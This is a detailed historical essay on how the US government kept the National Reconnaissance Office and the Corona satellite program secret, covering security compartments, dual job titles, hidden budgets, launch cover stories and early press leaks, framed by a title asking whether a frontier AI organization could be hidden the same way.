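# The secret existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, the Corona satellites, and whether a frontier AI organization could be hidden the same way

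## What were the NRO and Corona, and why were they made secret?

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and runs US spy satellites. The Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) founded it in September 1961, and the government kept its existence classified until September 18, 1992. Corona, the first satellite program to bring photographs back from orbit, began before the NRO and became part of it when the agency was founded. Its satellites photographed the Soviet Union and other closed countries from 1960 to 1972, and the government didn't declassify the program until February 1995. The records now open show how a state hid a large technical organization, and they can be used to test whether an organization running frontier AI (models at or near the best existing capability) could also stay unacknowledged for decades.

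The intelligence historian Richelson (2003) observes in *Civilians, Spies, and Blue Suits* that the NRO differed from most government bodies because its existence was secret and its components belonged to other organizations: the Air Force, the CIA and, from 1962, the Navy. It managed the National Reconnaissance Program (NRP), which covered all photography and signal interception by satellite and by aircraft flying over other countries' territory. In September 1961 the program consisted of Corona, half a dozen other satellite projects, the U-2 spy plane, the faster aircraft planned to follow it, and patrol planes that listened for radars in China. A board of intelligence chiefs set the requirements for what the NRO should target, and a separate National Photographic Interpretation Center interpreted the pictures.

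### How a Corona mission worked

A Corona satellite had a camera, a supply of film and a return capsule. The Air Force launched it on a converted Thor ballistic missile, and a Lockheed upper stage called Agena carried the camera into an orbit passing near both poles. As the Earth turned beneath it, successive passes took the camera over different strips of Soviet territory. The exposed film wound into the capsule, which separated at the end of the mission, dropped back through the atmosphere and opened a parachute. An aircraft waiting over the Pacific caught it in mid-air. Later satellites carried more than one capsule, and later cameras worked in pairs to give a stereoscopic view.

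The Air Force's reconnaissance satellite project, WS-117L, planned to develop film on board, scan it and radio the images to ground stations. *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance*, by the official historian Perry (1973), traces the idea of returning the film in a capsule to a June 1956 paper from Rand, a research institute that advised the Air Force. A capsule could bring back far more information in a given time than a radio link could. But the pictures would arrive days late, too late to warn of an attack, and nobody had shown that an object could survive the fall from orbital height until engineers recovered the first missile nose cones in 1957.

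The United States recovered no capsule from Corona's first twelve launches, and a timer fault brought one test vehicle down in northern Norway instead of the central Pacific. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, repeatedly went to the White House to persuade an angry President Eisenhower not to cancel the program, according to Perry's *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program 1960-1965*, which the NRO kept classified until 2011. The thirteenth launch brought back a capsule of instruments on August 12, 1960. The fourteenth, on August 18, carried film. That one-day mission produced more imagery of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights had, according to Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007).

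The cameras improved steadily, and each had a number with the letters KH, for KEYHOLE. Resolution here means roughly the size of the smallest object an interpreter can make out on the ground. *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (Richelson, 2012) is the source of the figures and also lists two sister programs: ARGON, which made maps, and LANYARD, a short-lived attempt at closer views.

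| Camera | Program | Missions | Years | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KH-1 | Corona | 10 | 1959–1960 | 40 feet |
| KH-2 | Corona | 10 | 1960–1961 | 25 feet |
| KH-3 | Corona | 6 | 1961–1962 | 12–25 feet |
| KH-4 | Corona | 26 | 1962–1963 | 10–25 feet |
| KH-4A | Corona | 52 | 1963–1969 | 9–25 feet |
| KH-4B | Corona | 17 | 1967–1972 | 6 feet |
| KH-5 | ARGON | 12 | 1962–1964 | 460 feet |
| KH-6 | LANYARD | 3 | 1963 | 4–6 feet |

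Published counts of the launches differ because they include different flights. Missions using the six Corona cameras total 121. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Corona Facts* numbers the launches from 1 to 145, beginning with a test attempt on February 28, 1959. That series includes flights without a camera, three of them among the first eleven. It probably also includes ARGON and LANYARD, since both borrowed Corona's equipment or organization. Adding them brings the total to 136, and test flights would explain the remaining nine. Resolution figures also differ. The NRO gives Corona's original resolution as 25 feet, which matches Richelson's figure for the second camera rather than the 40 feet of the first. The sources agree that Corona produced over 800,000 images on 2.1 million feet of film, with each frame covering on average about 10 miles by 120.

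### Levels, compartments and the "fact of"

American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the harm its disclosure would do. For the most sensitive matters, the government adds a compartment, a control system that limits information to a list of named people, so even someone with a Top Secret clearance cannot see it unless they are on the list.

Eisenhower created the security compartment for satellite photographs on August 26, 1960, eight days after the launch of the first successful Corona mission. It was called TALENT-KEYHOLE and extended TALENT, the system that already protected U-2 photographs. Five senior officials, including the secretaries of state and defense, were personally responsible for approving each person in their own organizations, and those admitted could discuss the material only with others they knew had been admitted. In 1961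 a second system, BYEMAN, began to protect the satellites' design, sensors and capabilities, with a separate codeword for each satellite program. An analyst could therefore study Corona photographs for years under TALENT-KEYHOLE without being cleared to know how the camera worked.

Officials can classify the existence of an activity, which they call the "fact of" it, at a different level from its details. In June 1963 the CIA's security office explained the rule for the new agency in a memo quoted by Richelson (2008) in *Out of the Black*. The title "NRO" was Secret, while the existence within the government of the NRP, the program the office ran, was Top Secret.

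An open secret is something people discuss in public although the government still treats it as classified. Official acknowledgment is a statement by an authorized official that the thing exists. Press reports do not count as acknowledgment, however numerous or accurate they are, and the difference has legal and diplomatic consequences.

### SAMOS, the satellite program in the telephone book

By 1960 the United States had two programs for photographing the Soviet Union from orbit. One of them, SAMOS, was public. SAMOS was the Air Force's new name for its part of WS-117L, and Perry describes its security controls as high but ordinary. The Air Force announced that it was building the satellites but classified how they worked.

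Corona had split off from the same effort in early 1958 for diplomatic rather than technical reasons. According to Perry, planners considered an open and a secret version of the Thor-launched satellite side by side, with the same boosters, upper stages and cameras, and essentially the same people. Since 1955 Eisenhower's administration had been committing itself to the use of space for peaceful purposes, and in 1957 it took proposals in that spirit to the United Nations. Air Force missile officers feared that if other countries accepted such terms, the President would have to forbid reconnaissance from space. That would end an acknowledged program, but a secret one run by the CIA might continue. Eisenhower approved Corona in February 1958 as insurance, and the Air Force flew it under the name Discoverer, supposedly a series of scientific satellites.

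Perry observes that the officers who wanted secrecy had the most faith that satellite reconnaissance would work, while those who favored an open program tended to doubt it.

By contrast, General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, and General Bernard Schriever, who ran Air Force research and development, talked publicly about SAMOS and its goals from January 1960. Eisenhower himself required that the program's existence remain unclassified and that its operations and pictures be secret. In September 1960 he wanted stricter secrecy for a planned high-resolution satellite, which became GAMBIT. He conceded that anyone could guess the United States would try to improve on SAMOS, but he wanted that work kept "black", meaning that the government would not acknowledge it at all.

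On May 1, 1960, Francis Gary Powers took off from Peshawar in Pakistan in a CIA U-2, bound for Bodø in Norway by way of a suspected missile base at Plesetsk. Soviet forces shot the plane down over the Urals and captured him. Eisenhower ended flights over Soviet territory, and a planned summit with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, collapsed in recrimination. The United States now urgently needed a working reconnaissance satellite and had none. Corona had failed eleven times. SAMOS was in confusion, and on May 31 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told the president that meeting every requirement proposed for it would cost five to ten billion dollars a year.

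Eisenhower ordered a review. On August 25, a week after the first successful Corona mission, the reviewers advised the National Security Council to remove the layers of military bureaucracy around SAMOS and put it directly under the secretary of the Air Force. Within days the secretary set up an Office of Missile and Satellite Systems inside his own office and a project office in Los Angeles. In practice both reported to the under secretary, Joseph Charyk, an engineer and former Air Force chief scientist.

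Dudley C. Sharp was the secretary who signed those orders. Richelson names Sharp in the 2003 monograph and in an earlier collection of documents, Richelson (2000), but the later *Out of the Black* mistakenly credits Eugene Zuckert. Zuckert served in the Kennedy administration, which took office in January 1961. Perry writes that almost all the Air Force's civilian officials were new that year, with only Charyk staying on, and that Zuckert, as secretary, confirmed Charyk's authority over reconnaissance in the autumn.

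The August changes were not secret. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported them matter-of-factly. The Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory for April 1961 listed the director of the SAMOS project and the new office, with the subheading "Satellite Reconnaissance".

### One office for two agencies

The August 1960 arrangement covered only the Air Force and left Corona as a joint venture of the Air Force and the CIA that rested mostly on trust between Charyk and Bissell. Two scientists who had sat on the review, James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, pressed for a permanent joint institution. They had helped persuade Eisenhower to approve Corona, and they admired how the two agencies had worked together on it and on the U-2. They also disliked that Bissell had taken reconnaissance with him when he moved to the head of the CIA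 directorate for espionage and covert action. Kennedy's new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, wanted a more formal relationship too.

Charyk had another motive, which concerned both secrecy and power. The Army and the Navy each wanted their own satellites. An Army mapping program would have brought many more people into contact with reconnaissance, because the two kinds of satellite shared rockets, launch pads and eventually photographs. In the paper he sent McNamara on July 24, 1961, Charyk recalled that the previous year's orders had consisted partly of spoken instructions and partly of directives that were "purposely incomplete, vague or misleading". That had worked while everyone involved knew what the orders really meant, but those people had since been replaced, and their successors were relying on the wording. A closely related memo released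 by the National Reconnaissance Office includes a warning about the growing number of people who knew about these matters and a request that every effort be made to keep the new arrangements out of the press.

The paper came with two draft agreements. Under the first, the CIA's deputy director for plans (Bissell) would head a covert National Reconnaissance Office, with the under secretary of the Air Force (Charyk) as his deputy. Under the second, a single special assistant to the secretary of defense would run everything, with support from the CIA. Charyk attached a list of fifteen pros and cons. One advantage he listed for the first draft was that it called for no visible change in anybody's organization. One drawback of the second was that the Defense Department would have to conduct large covert operations by methods completely foreign to it. None of the fifteen points is about whether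 to hide the office at all, which he took for granted.

The office he had in mind was also easy to hide. His original plan gave the director and deputy separate staffs of no more than twenty people in total, and no shared headquarters. The office "would not direct anything as an office", in his words; the two men would act through the authority each already had in his own agency. Outsiders would see only an under secretary of the Air Force and a CIA official, each working at his usual desk.

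McNamara signed a version of the first draft on August 7. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who headed both the CIA and US intelligence as a whole, did not like it. He reproached Bissell for negotiating without him. Bissell, whose standing had already suffered from the failed Bay of Pigs landing in April, offered to resign. Dulles did not want a CIA officer to hold authority over military personnel and take the blame if something went wrong. He proposed joint leadership instead and wanted the terms in a letter rather than a formal treaty between agencies.

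The founding document of the NRO is a four-page letter from Gilpatric to Dulles, dated September 6, 1961. Gilpatric confirmed their agreement to set up the NRP and the NRO under a uniform security system and the joint direction of Charyk and Bissell. He also named the under secretary of the Air Force as McNamara's special assistant for reconnaissance. He did not specify which agency would do what. The White House group that supervised covert activities refused to ratify the arrangement, chiefly because General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, thought the work too important for divided management. The office operated anyway, and a second agreement, dated May 2, 1962, provided for a single director. Charyk got the post.

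### Kennedy's decision and the case against it

Restrictions on public discussion of the satellites began shortly before Kennedy took office, although historians usually credit him with ending that discussion, and he did make the policy general. A chronology prepared inside the National Reconnaissance Office dates the first restrictions to January 17, 1961, three days before his inauguration. The Air Force could announce that a SAMOS satellite had launched and reached orbit, but could say nothing afterward about whether it had succeeded. Time's *All Seeing Satellite*, published in the following weeks, put the change earlier still and blamed the U-2 affair for the silence of an Air Force that had once talked fairly freely. Perry's evidence does not quite support this, since he found particularly blatant public statements as late as December 1960. The U-2 affair seems to have changed the mood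 first, and the rules followed some months later.

Restrictions on publicity tightened quickly under Kennedy. On January 26 the Pentagon's head of public affairs told the President that the press would learn far less about the next SAMOS launch. In February General White, who had done much of the public talking a year before, ordered all major commands to comply strictly with the restrictions. In March the new administration, worried about how Moscow might react, asked Charyk's office for a plan to keep the pictures coming without provoking political countermeasures. The resulting plan, known as RAINCOAT, was issued on April 3. It called for controlling information about every military space activity, so that reconnaissance launches would not stand out.

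The change took another year to complete. The third SAMOS satellite exploded on its pad on September 9, 1961, three days after Gilpatric's letter, and the Air Force still announced it. In March 1962 McNamara, irritated by published reports of Discoverer capsules, asked, "Can't we hide these activities completely?" Charyk's office replied that it could not abruptly silence one program without drawing attention to it, and that a single policy had to cover them all. Gilpatric signed that policy on March 23. It classified the details of all military space programs, including harmless ones, so that secrecy would not single out the sensitive ones.

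Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, explains that Kennedy wanted secrecy because he feared Soviet interference. The Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 and might try to do something similar to a satellite, especially if the United States admitted to spying from space. This concern had a basis in a formal intelligence estimate of probable foreign reactions, which the DCI issued in August 1960, before the first film came back. The estimate concluded that acknowledgment would compel the Soviets to respond. This reasoning applied even if Moscow already knew about the satellites. Soviet leaders who knew privately could let them pass, but if Washington announced them, a government that had made so much of the U-2 would find it humiliating to do nothing.

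Some of Kennedy's advisers disagreed, arguing that a covert program was easier to depict as illicit. Richard Leghorn, whose company Itek made Corona's camera, had made a similar argument in April 1959. He wrote that secrecy placed the satellites in the context of espionage, the worst possible context for defending them, and called for an imaginative political campaign on their behalf. State Department officials also argued against secrecy in 1960 and 1962. They proposed "responsible openness" about SAMOS, and later an international register in which each country would declare the purpose of what it launched. They said that Soviet-style national secrecy was losing its value and that American secrecy about satellites would too, so the United States should win acceptance for observation as a peaceful use of space while it still had a choice.

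The defenders of secrecy had two replies. The first was that disclosure could not be undone. The second came in April 1962 from Brigadier General Robert Curtin, Charyk's chief of staff. He argued that because aircraft took better pictures, there was no scientific reason to photograph the ground from orbit except where aircraft could not go. The more the United States talked about its satellites, the more obvious it would become that their purpose was to photograph countries that had not given permission. Curtin's argument is strong against the State Department's hope that talking about the satellites would make them seem legitimate, but it does less to support the fear that Moscow would attack one.

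There was some direct evidence against that fear. Eisenhower later recalled that during angry exchanges at the Paris summit in May 1960, Khrushchev said he objected only to airplanes and that any nation was free to photograph Soviet territory from satellites. Perry faults the State Department for overlooking the remark, since a Soviet Union that already tolerated satellites would not need to be offered concessions. The remark equally weakens the case for concealment. But one sentence spoken in a quarrel was no guarantee, and Soviet representatives protested loudly against American "space espionage" for some years afterwards. The protests faded once the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites.

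Another motive for secrecy was to avoid embarrassing the country. By 1962 the CIA had spent three years hiding its satellite work behind a false scientific program called Discoverer, and any disclosure of its role would have exposed the deception. Charyk did not believe that the Soviets were fooled, and Perry thought a competent press-clipping service was enough to establish what the satellites were for.

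In May 1962, Kennedy asked a committee to find a diplomatic position that would neither restrict the satellites nor compromise the secret programs. It reported within five weeks, and on July 10 he approved its recommendations. These included continuing the practice of not identifying individual military launches by their purpose, while allowing officials to speak somewhat more openly about the military space program in general.

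## How was the agency's existence hidden in daily practice?

The policy that Kennedy approved in July 1962 covered launches and public statements. Staff also needed rules for office tasks, such as addressing an envelope to the NRO or entering its money in an Air Force budget. The most basic of these rules concerned the agency's name.

### A classified name

Under the CIA security office's memo of June 14, 1963, an official with only a Secret clearance could in principle know that the NRO existed without knowing that it ran a single national program. According to Richelson, the security office also explained in the memo how to refer to the agency's leaders, staff and organization in unclassified papers without using the classified words, and asked each recipient to brief subordinates on "the covert nature of NRO".

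The CIA's *Security Controls and Classification Applicable to the National Reconnaissance Office* (1970) is a later edition of the same rules. It replaced one from 1968, which recipients had to destroy. The agency's name, its initials and the title of its director were Secret, and anyone who used them in a new document had to handle that document inside a compartment. Senders had to address packages and envelopes to an Air Force lieutenant colonel, the executive officer of SAFSS, in room 4C1000 of the Pentagon, and not to the director of the NRO. SAFSS was the Air Force's abbreviation for the office that served as the NRO staff's cover (its false or incomplete public explanation). The CIA's security officer called the NRO itself "a cover organization", although strictly speaking it was the organization being hidden.

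The CIA had to tell more people the agency's name in order to forbid them from using it. The 1970 memo went out in at least 47 numbered copies. The recipients included security officers for the Vice President, the National Security Council, the Budget Bureau, the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission. Each of those offices then had a written record of the agency's name, its director's name and public post, and its room number.

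### The compartments at work

To enter BYEMAN, the compartment for the satellites themselves, a person had to need the information and pass a background investigation. Security officers then "read in" the newcomer to one satellite at a time, so someone cleared for Corona was not automatically told about its high-resolution companion, GAMBIT. People who joined TALENT-KEYHOLE to use the photographs received a security briefing and signed a secrecy agreement. According to Richelson's collection of founding documents, a March 1964 Defense Department directive placed all papers on the NRP in BYEMAN, which gave the agency's charters and management correspondence the same protection as its cameras.

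Separating the two compartments caused trouble at once, because people who interpret photographs need to know something about the camera. In January 1962 the senior Defense Department representative at the National Photographic Interpretation Center complained to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that some organizations that would have to interpret film from Corona's new camera system, such as the Strategic Air Command, could not be told about the system. National security interests, he wrote, "have already suffered materially for the sake of a very questionable security requirement". He did not name the agency responsible, but Richelson has no doubt that it was the NRO.

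Six months later Charyk introduced a partial remedy in a memo to the program directors of the NRO (1962), the basic directive on how the agency would work. His staff would fully brief the intelligence chief of each military service and three of that chief's "workers", as well as similar small groups at the DIA, the interpretation center and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. These people would then order any necessary preparations on their own authority, without giving the reason. Technical data would follow under the clearance for the product. A subordinate might therefore spend months preparing for a new kind of film and never learn what had prompted the order. The arrangement relied on a handful of officers to foresee everything their organizations would need.

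The compartments also left insiders ignorant of their own program's history. Perry blames many of the NRO's later management quarrels on misinformation about Corona's origins, which few people had witnessed. His main example is John McCone, who succeeded Dulles as DCI. In February 1964 McCone claimed that the CIA had taken on Corona because the Air Force refused to develop it, but Air Force officers had been among those who wanted a secret satellite program under the CIA. Corona was then only six years old, and many of its founders were still at work.

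By 1967 the intelligence agencies wanted looser rules. The board of intelligence chiefs agreed to acknowledge, at the Secret level, that the United States had a satellite photography program, and to let Secret and Top Secret publications refer to satellites as a source. In a draft letter to Richard Helms, then Director of Central Intelligence, an official of the NRO (1967) protested that he had not expected such a sweeping decision and that it directly affected the security of operations. Alexander Flax, the NRO's director, asked Helms to accept an extra paragraph. It would allow the program to be acknowledged at the Secret level, restrict the details to people with special clearances, and remind officials that national policy forbade them to discuss the program publicly. Flax was trying to limit the concession so that more people inside the government could know the satellites existed, while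 the National Reconnaissance Program, which ran them, stayed hidden.

The agency kept to its security compartments even after newspapers had printed its name. In July 1976 the CIA's Special Security Center wanted to reclassify the initials NRO and NRP and to remove some of the compartmented protection. The NRO staff (1976) found the center's justifications unconvincing and advised their chief to accept the reclassification but refuse to remove the protection.

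### An office inside other offices

Charyk's original plan was for an office that would not itself direct anything, but his July 1962 memo described the NRO as an operating agency. Its Washington staff planned which targets each satellite would photograph. They had direct communications to the control station at Sunnyvale, California, so they could change a satellite's targets while it was in orbit if the weather or the intelligence changed. To hide the people, rooms and telephones this work required, Charyk had the NRO "concealed entirely within other agencies". Every senior official had two titles, a real one that was classified and another for public use.

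| Position in the NRO | Public position |
|---|---|
| Director | Under Secretary of the Air Force |
| Director of the NRO staff | Director, Office of Space Systems, in the office of the Air Force secretary |
| Director of Program A (Air Force satellites) | Director of Special Projects, in the office of the Air Force secretary, at El Segundo, California |
| Director of Program B (CIA projects) | Deputy Director for Research, CIA |
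| Director of Program C (Navy satellites) | Director of Naval Intelligence |

The cover was strong because the senior public positions were real. The Air Force has an under secretary and the Navy has a director of intelligence, and a visitor who asked for either man would have found him doing that job. The Office of Space Systems was more artificial, but it drew its supplies and administrative support from the Air Force secretary's office like any other part of that office.

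Charyk also kept the agency small by defining it narrowly. Only the director, his staff, the program directors, their project directors and a few key officers belonged to the NRO. Much larger groups worked for it without belonging to it. The director of Program A, for instance, held an "additional duty" that gave him control over the parts of the Air Force Space Systems Division working on satellites for the NRO. Charyk divided the people outside the agency into those who worked on its projects full time, those who did so part time, and those who only knew about the work. He wrote that the narrow definition kept the agency small and made it "more easily concealed", even though it would inevitably control large resources.

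Each program director had to send Charyk two organization charts with two sets of job descriptions, one showing what people really did and the other what they appeared to do. The director also had to list the outsiders he couldn't do without, so that Charyk could stop their home services from transferring them. A service that supported the NRO could not say so outside the agency's own channels. It could only report the total men and resources committed to "work assigned under the provisions of" a certain paragraph in a Top Secret directive. The NRO put the cover into effect before it was finished, and the staff's organization chart lists the public titles of several posts as to be determined.

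The NRO's staff transferred in from the military services and the CIA for a full tour of duty. They answered only to their NRO supervisors and did not represent the organizations that had sent them, but to outsiders they were still Air Force majors or Navy engineers. On September 18, 1992, the day the government acknowledged the agency, its director, Martin Faga, told staff to keep naming only their parent organizations for the time being.

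The cover was weakest at hiding the Air Force's role. Charyk had run SAMOS when it was public, so anyone who had kept the Pentagon's 1961 telephone directory could guess what an Office of Space Systems under him was likely to do. The cover was much better at hiding that the CIA and the Navy belonged to the same organization and that the under secretary ran parts of both.

### Money, contracts and Congress

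With the U-2, the CIA had already worked out how to buy an aircraft in secret. The NRO's historian Laurie (2001) writes in *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* that the CIA paid for it from "unvouchered" funds, which the President and the DCI could spend without telling Congress how much had gone where. Bissell made out the first check to Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's manager for the aircraft, and mailed it to Johnson's home in a plain envelope to keep it out of the company's mail room. Fewer than 350 people in the government and at Lockheed knew about the U-2 before the Soviets shot one down.

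The CIA let the contracts for Corona's cameras and controlled access to the program, but the Air Force supplied the Thor missiles and Agena upper stages, and so paid about 90 percent of the cost. Perry writes that the Air Force could afford the money but that concealing it was "abominably difficult". Early in 1959 one faction in the Air Force wanted to give up the secrecy and merge Corona's successor into the open space program. The CIA refused, because that would have meant admitting that Discoverer had been a cover for Corona. It judged that paying for another year was less risky than trusting the Air Force to keep quiet about its part.

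Lockheed complicated the accounts further because it had contracts with both the CIA and the Air Force and was building closely related equipment for Corona and the acknowledged WS-117L. Perry found some signs that the company was charging Corona for WS-117L work, though he can't say how much. Lockheed may have been tempted to do this because few of the people who might have compared the two sets of bills could see both.

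The 1962 directive put all the covert money in the Air Force's budget and made the CIA responsible for awarding all the covert contracts. The NRO's comptroller passed funds to the program directors after Charyk approved the work. Where an Air Force or Navy program director was managing a covert contract, the CIA could assign its own purchasing officers to work alongside him. The Air Force's budget was large enough to hide a satellite program, and the CIA was used to buying things without saying what they were for. The division also meant that an outsider who found the money in the Air Force's accounts would not find the matching contracts there.

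Information could still leak through private companies. In October 1960 the Air Force wanted to investigate a paper on SAMOS that Congressman Bill Miller had given to the secretary of defense. It contained classified information, and Miller had apparently got it from a defense contractor and from the Air Force itself. SAMOS had only ordinary security, and the case helps explain why the CIA insisted on deciding for itself who at Lockheed and the other Corona contractors knew about the program.

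Congress had to approve the NRO's funding, which sat among what Laurie describes as nondescript lines in the defense budget. The defense subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees handled it. Melvin Laird, then a House member and later secretary of defense, recalled that when the office was new, only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew of its existence and funding. He remembered the committee chairman, George Mahon, warning them about secrecy, and Eisenhower lecturing him and Gerald Ford over breakfast at the White House on why the program had to be classified. Laird was recalling this long afterward and may have confused separate events. Eisenhower left office eight months before the NRO was founded, so the breakfast must have been about the satellites rather than the agency. Laird's figure of five covers only one House committee, but it fits the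 rest of Laurie's evidence, which suggests that very few legislators knew about the NRO in the 1960s.

Those few did not ask many questions either. The subcommittees responsible for intelligence typically met about five times a year in the 1960s, for a few hours, and usually kept no record. The committees had fewer than thirty staff members between them, most without the necessary clearances. One CIA man remembered that officials practically had to beg for hearings on the agency's budget. Laurie gives several reasons: satellites were hard for a layman to understand, work on a secret program won no votes at home, most members trusted the men who ran intelligence, and some were afraid of letting something slip. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said there were subjects he would rather not have information on, both as a member of Congress and as a citizen.

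The secret was also easier to keep because the chairmen hardly ever changed. The Senate Appropriations Committee had three between 1947 and 1969, and Senator Richard Russell, who led the Senate's work on intelligence for most of that time, could stop almost any bill he disliked. Members introduced more than two hundred resolutions for closer oversight of intelligence between 1947 and 1974, but most were not serious attempts, and the executive branch or the chairmen blocked many. The hidden budget therefore depended more on the consent of a few elderly legislators, who could have ended it at any time, than on clever bookkeeping. This arrangement gave the NRO money quickly and with little paperwork, a freedom that led to a financial scandal in the 1990s.

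### Launches in public view

Nobody could hide a rocket leaving the coast of California, so a launch needed a reason. For its first years Corona's reason was Discoverer.

Until late 1958 Corona was officially part of WS-117L, which everyone knew was a reconnaissance program. Corona's managers feared that Eisenhower would cancel it if the public kept connecting the two. On December 4 they separated Corona from the rest of WS-117L and put it under a "research satellite" program called Discoverer. Perry describes an elaborate cover plan to persuade suspicious but uninformed onlookers that Discoverer really was a research program. The plan had to explain everything an outsider could observe: the Thor and its upper stage, the orbit, the returning capsule, and the aircraft sent to catch it over the Pacific. Research into spaceflight and recovery explained all of these and could be publicly announced.

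The cover story was sometimes true, which helped. The first two Discoverers were real test vehicles without cameras. The fourth, launched on June 25, 1959, carried a camera but, like the third, failed to reach orbit. The capsule of instruments recovered in August 1960 caused a public sensation. The first film came back within a week, under the Discoverer name and with the same explanation.

Yet press coverage had threatened the cover before the first launch. In June 1958 *Aviation Week* published an article about speeding up the Air Force's reconnaissance satellite. Bissell asked his director of administration, James Cunningham, how much of it matched Corona. Cunningham reassured him that it was a clever mixture of "a few primary facts" with editorial speculation and "obvious deduction". This was less reassuring than Cunningham intended, because stopping leaks would not prevent journalists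 from working things out for themselves.

Officials considered more aggressive deceptions. At an October 1960 meeting in Charyk's office on how to protect the film that some SAMOS satellites were to return, participants suggested that the government deceive both the Soviets and the American public by announcing difficulties and failures when missions had succeeded. The blanket secrecy of March 1962 made such deceptions less necessary, since each launch no longer needed its own cover story. Richelson records the reasoning as "at night all cats are grey". The policy hurt the Pentagon's credibility, since it was visibly hiding something each time a military rocket went up, but it was far easier to keep up than a false scientific program.

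The government continued to use cover stories. The Air Force said the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, which it pursued from 1965 to 1969, would test whether astronauts could be of military use in space. The classified mission was to put a crewed surveillance satellite into orbit. The Air Force developed the spacecraft while the NRO ran the covert reconnaissance side, and the program spent $1.56 billion but never launched a crew. On April 26, 1972, the Navy's deep-sea submersible Trieste II surfaced about 350 miles north of Hawaii with an object salvaged from 16,400 feet down. The public explanation was that it was a "data package" belonging to the Scripps oceanographic institute. It was actually part of a film capsule from the first mission of HEXAGON, the big satellite that replaced Corona.

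### The weather satellites, 1972

That same year the NRO's director, John McLucas, proposed a cover story about the past. Photographic satellites carried a limited supply of film and could waste it on targets hidden by clouds. The NRO had therefore developed its own weather satellites, under the bland title Defense Systems Applications Program, to show where the sky was clear. By June 1972 the Pentagon was considering whether to release their data, which would also be useful to civilian forecasters at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

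Several of these satellites had already flown in secret, which posed a problem. On August 31 McLucas sent a solution to the Air Force chief of staff, General John D. Ryan. The next satellite, the first whose data would be mostly unclassified, would become the first operational Defense Meteorological Satellite, with a press release at its launch. If anyone asked about the earlier satellites, officials would describe them as research and development, although they had been operational and had supported both the reconnaissance program and other military operations.

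The replies, which Richelson summarizes, came within five weeks. The Air Force Systems Command, which developed the service's equipment, did not mind releasing the data but gave three reasons for not revealing that the Defense Department had a weather satellite system. The security office at its Space and Missile Systems Organization in California supported the command's position with six comments. Ryan was also willing to help NOAA but worried about declassifying the satellites' mission and issuing a press release. Only Tom Crawford, a senior official on the research side of the California organization, objected to the cover story. He suggested other ways to let NOAA benefit "without using the cover story".

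McLucas gave way on October 10. The Air Force would declassify the data and keep the rest of the program classified. If asked about the source, officials would say only that the data came from a classified military space program. In December the Systems Command said that any scientist could use the data to support a conclusion about the weather, and could volunteer the same description of its source.

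The compromise gave the forecasters their data and let the Air Force keep its satellites secret. It was also safer than the research story McLucas had first proposed. Military users already relied on the satellites' data, and any of them could have contradicted a false account of the program. Saying only that the program was classified avoided that risk.

The Air Force declassified the data in March 1973. The weather satellite became the first NRO-developed system that the government acknowledged, though without mentioning the NRO. Throughout his correspondence with Ryan, McLucas had written as a civilian Air Force official addressing the service's senior general about Air Force satellites, as the dual titles were meant to allow.

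## Why did press leaks not end the official secret?

The *New York Times* had already printed the NRO's name by the time McLucas wrote to General Ryan about the weather satellites. On January 22, 1971, near the end of a long article about President Nixon's dissatisfaction with the intelligence agencies, Benjamin Welles gave the office one sentence, which put its spending at a billion dollars a year. His magazine profile of Richard Helms, the DCI, in April mentioned the National Reconnaissance Program and described how aircraft caught the satellites' film, as they were still doing for Corona. According to Richelson, the January mention was so brief that no other journalist followed it up.

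The NRO also had trouble keeping senior officers quiet. On June 1, 1971, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lectured at a military college, and a student asked about secrets leaking into the newspapers. Moorer answered that the Soviets learned a great deal from the American press and revealed little themselves, so the United States had to spend money on satellite reconnaissance, and he gave the approximate annual figure. The lecture was Top Secret, but the subject was supposed to be restricted further, to people cleared for its compartment. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Admiral Moorer's Lecture at ICAF* (1971), a staff officer's account, reports that two of the NRO's staff then visited Moorer's aide, who did not seem very concerned and remarked that people seldom corrected the admiral. When they suggested briefing Moorer on the program, the aide replied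 that Moorer probably knew more about it than they did.

More references to the NRO followed. In August 1973 its staff complained in *Security Aspects of Congressional Statements and Testimony* that Pentagon witnesses had again gone beyond the security limits in front of congressional committees. The following January, the CIA's Special Security Center searched the press and found eight references to the NRO, beginning with Welles's. Although the articles were public, the CIA's list of them was still heavily redacted when The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, requested a review in August 2019. The website then obtained the full text except for one name.

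### An accident in the Senate

On October 12, 1973, a special Senate committee reported on how Congress should handle secret documents. At Senator Alan Cranston's request, its members had discussed telling the whole Senate how much money each intelligence agency was asking for, which would end the practice of hiding intelligence costs by inflating other budget figures. On the last page of the report, they listed the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office as agencies whose totals they wanted published. They apparently did not know that the National Reconnaissance Office's name was classified.

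The NRO's director wrote to the DCI on October 30 to ask how they should react. His letter survives as an attachment to the NRO's *Security Breach* (1974), a file about a different leak. He admitted it was hard to keep an organization "as large and as mature as the NRO completely covert", and said pressure to ease or abolish the special controls was growing.

A reporter, Laurence Stern, soon noticed the name in the Senate report as well. His *$1.5 Billion Secret in Sky* (Stern, 1973), published in the *Washington Post* on December 9, was the first major article about the agency. Stern connected the report with a dispute over James Plummer, a Lockheed satellite expert whom Nixon had nominated as under secretary of the Air Force. Senator William Proxmire had objected that the under secretary helped direct spy satellite programs from which Lockheed earned large sums. Proxmire had only hinted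 that the under secretary supervised the NRO, but Stern stated it openly. He estimated the agency's budget at $1.5 billion a year and wrote that former senior staff of the National Security Council, cleared for some of the most sensitive intelligence, had never heard of it.

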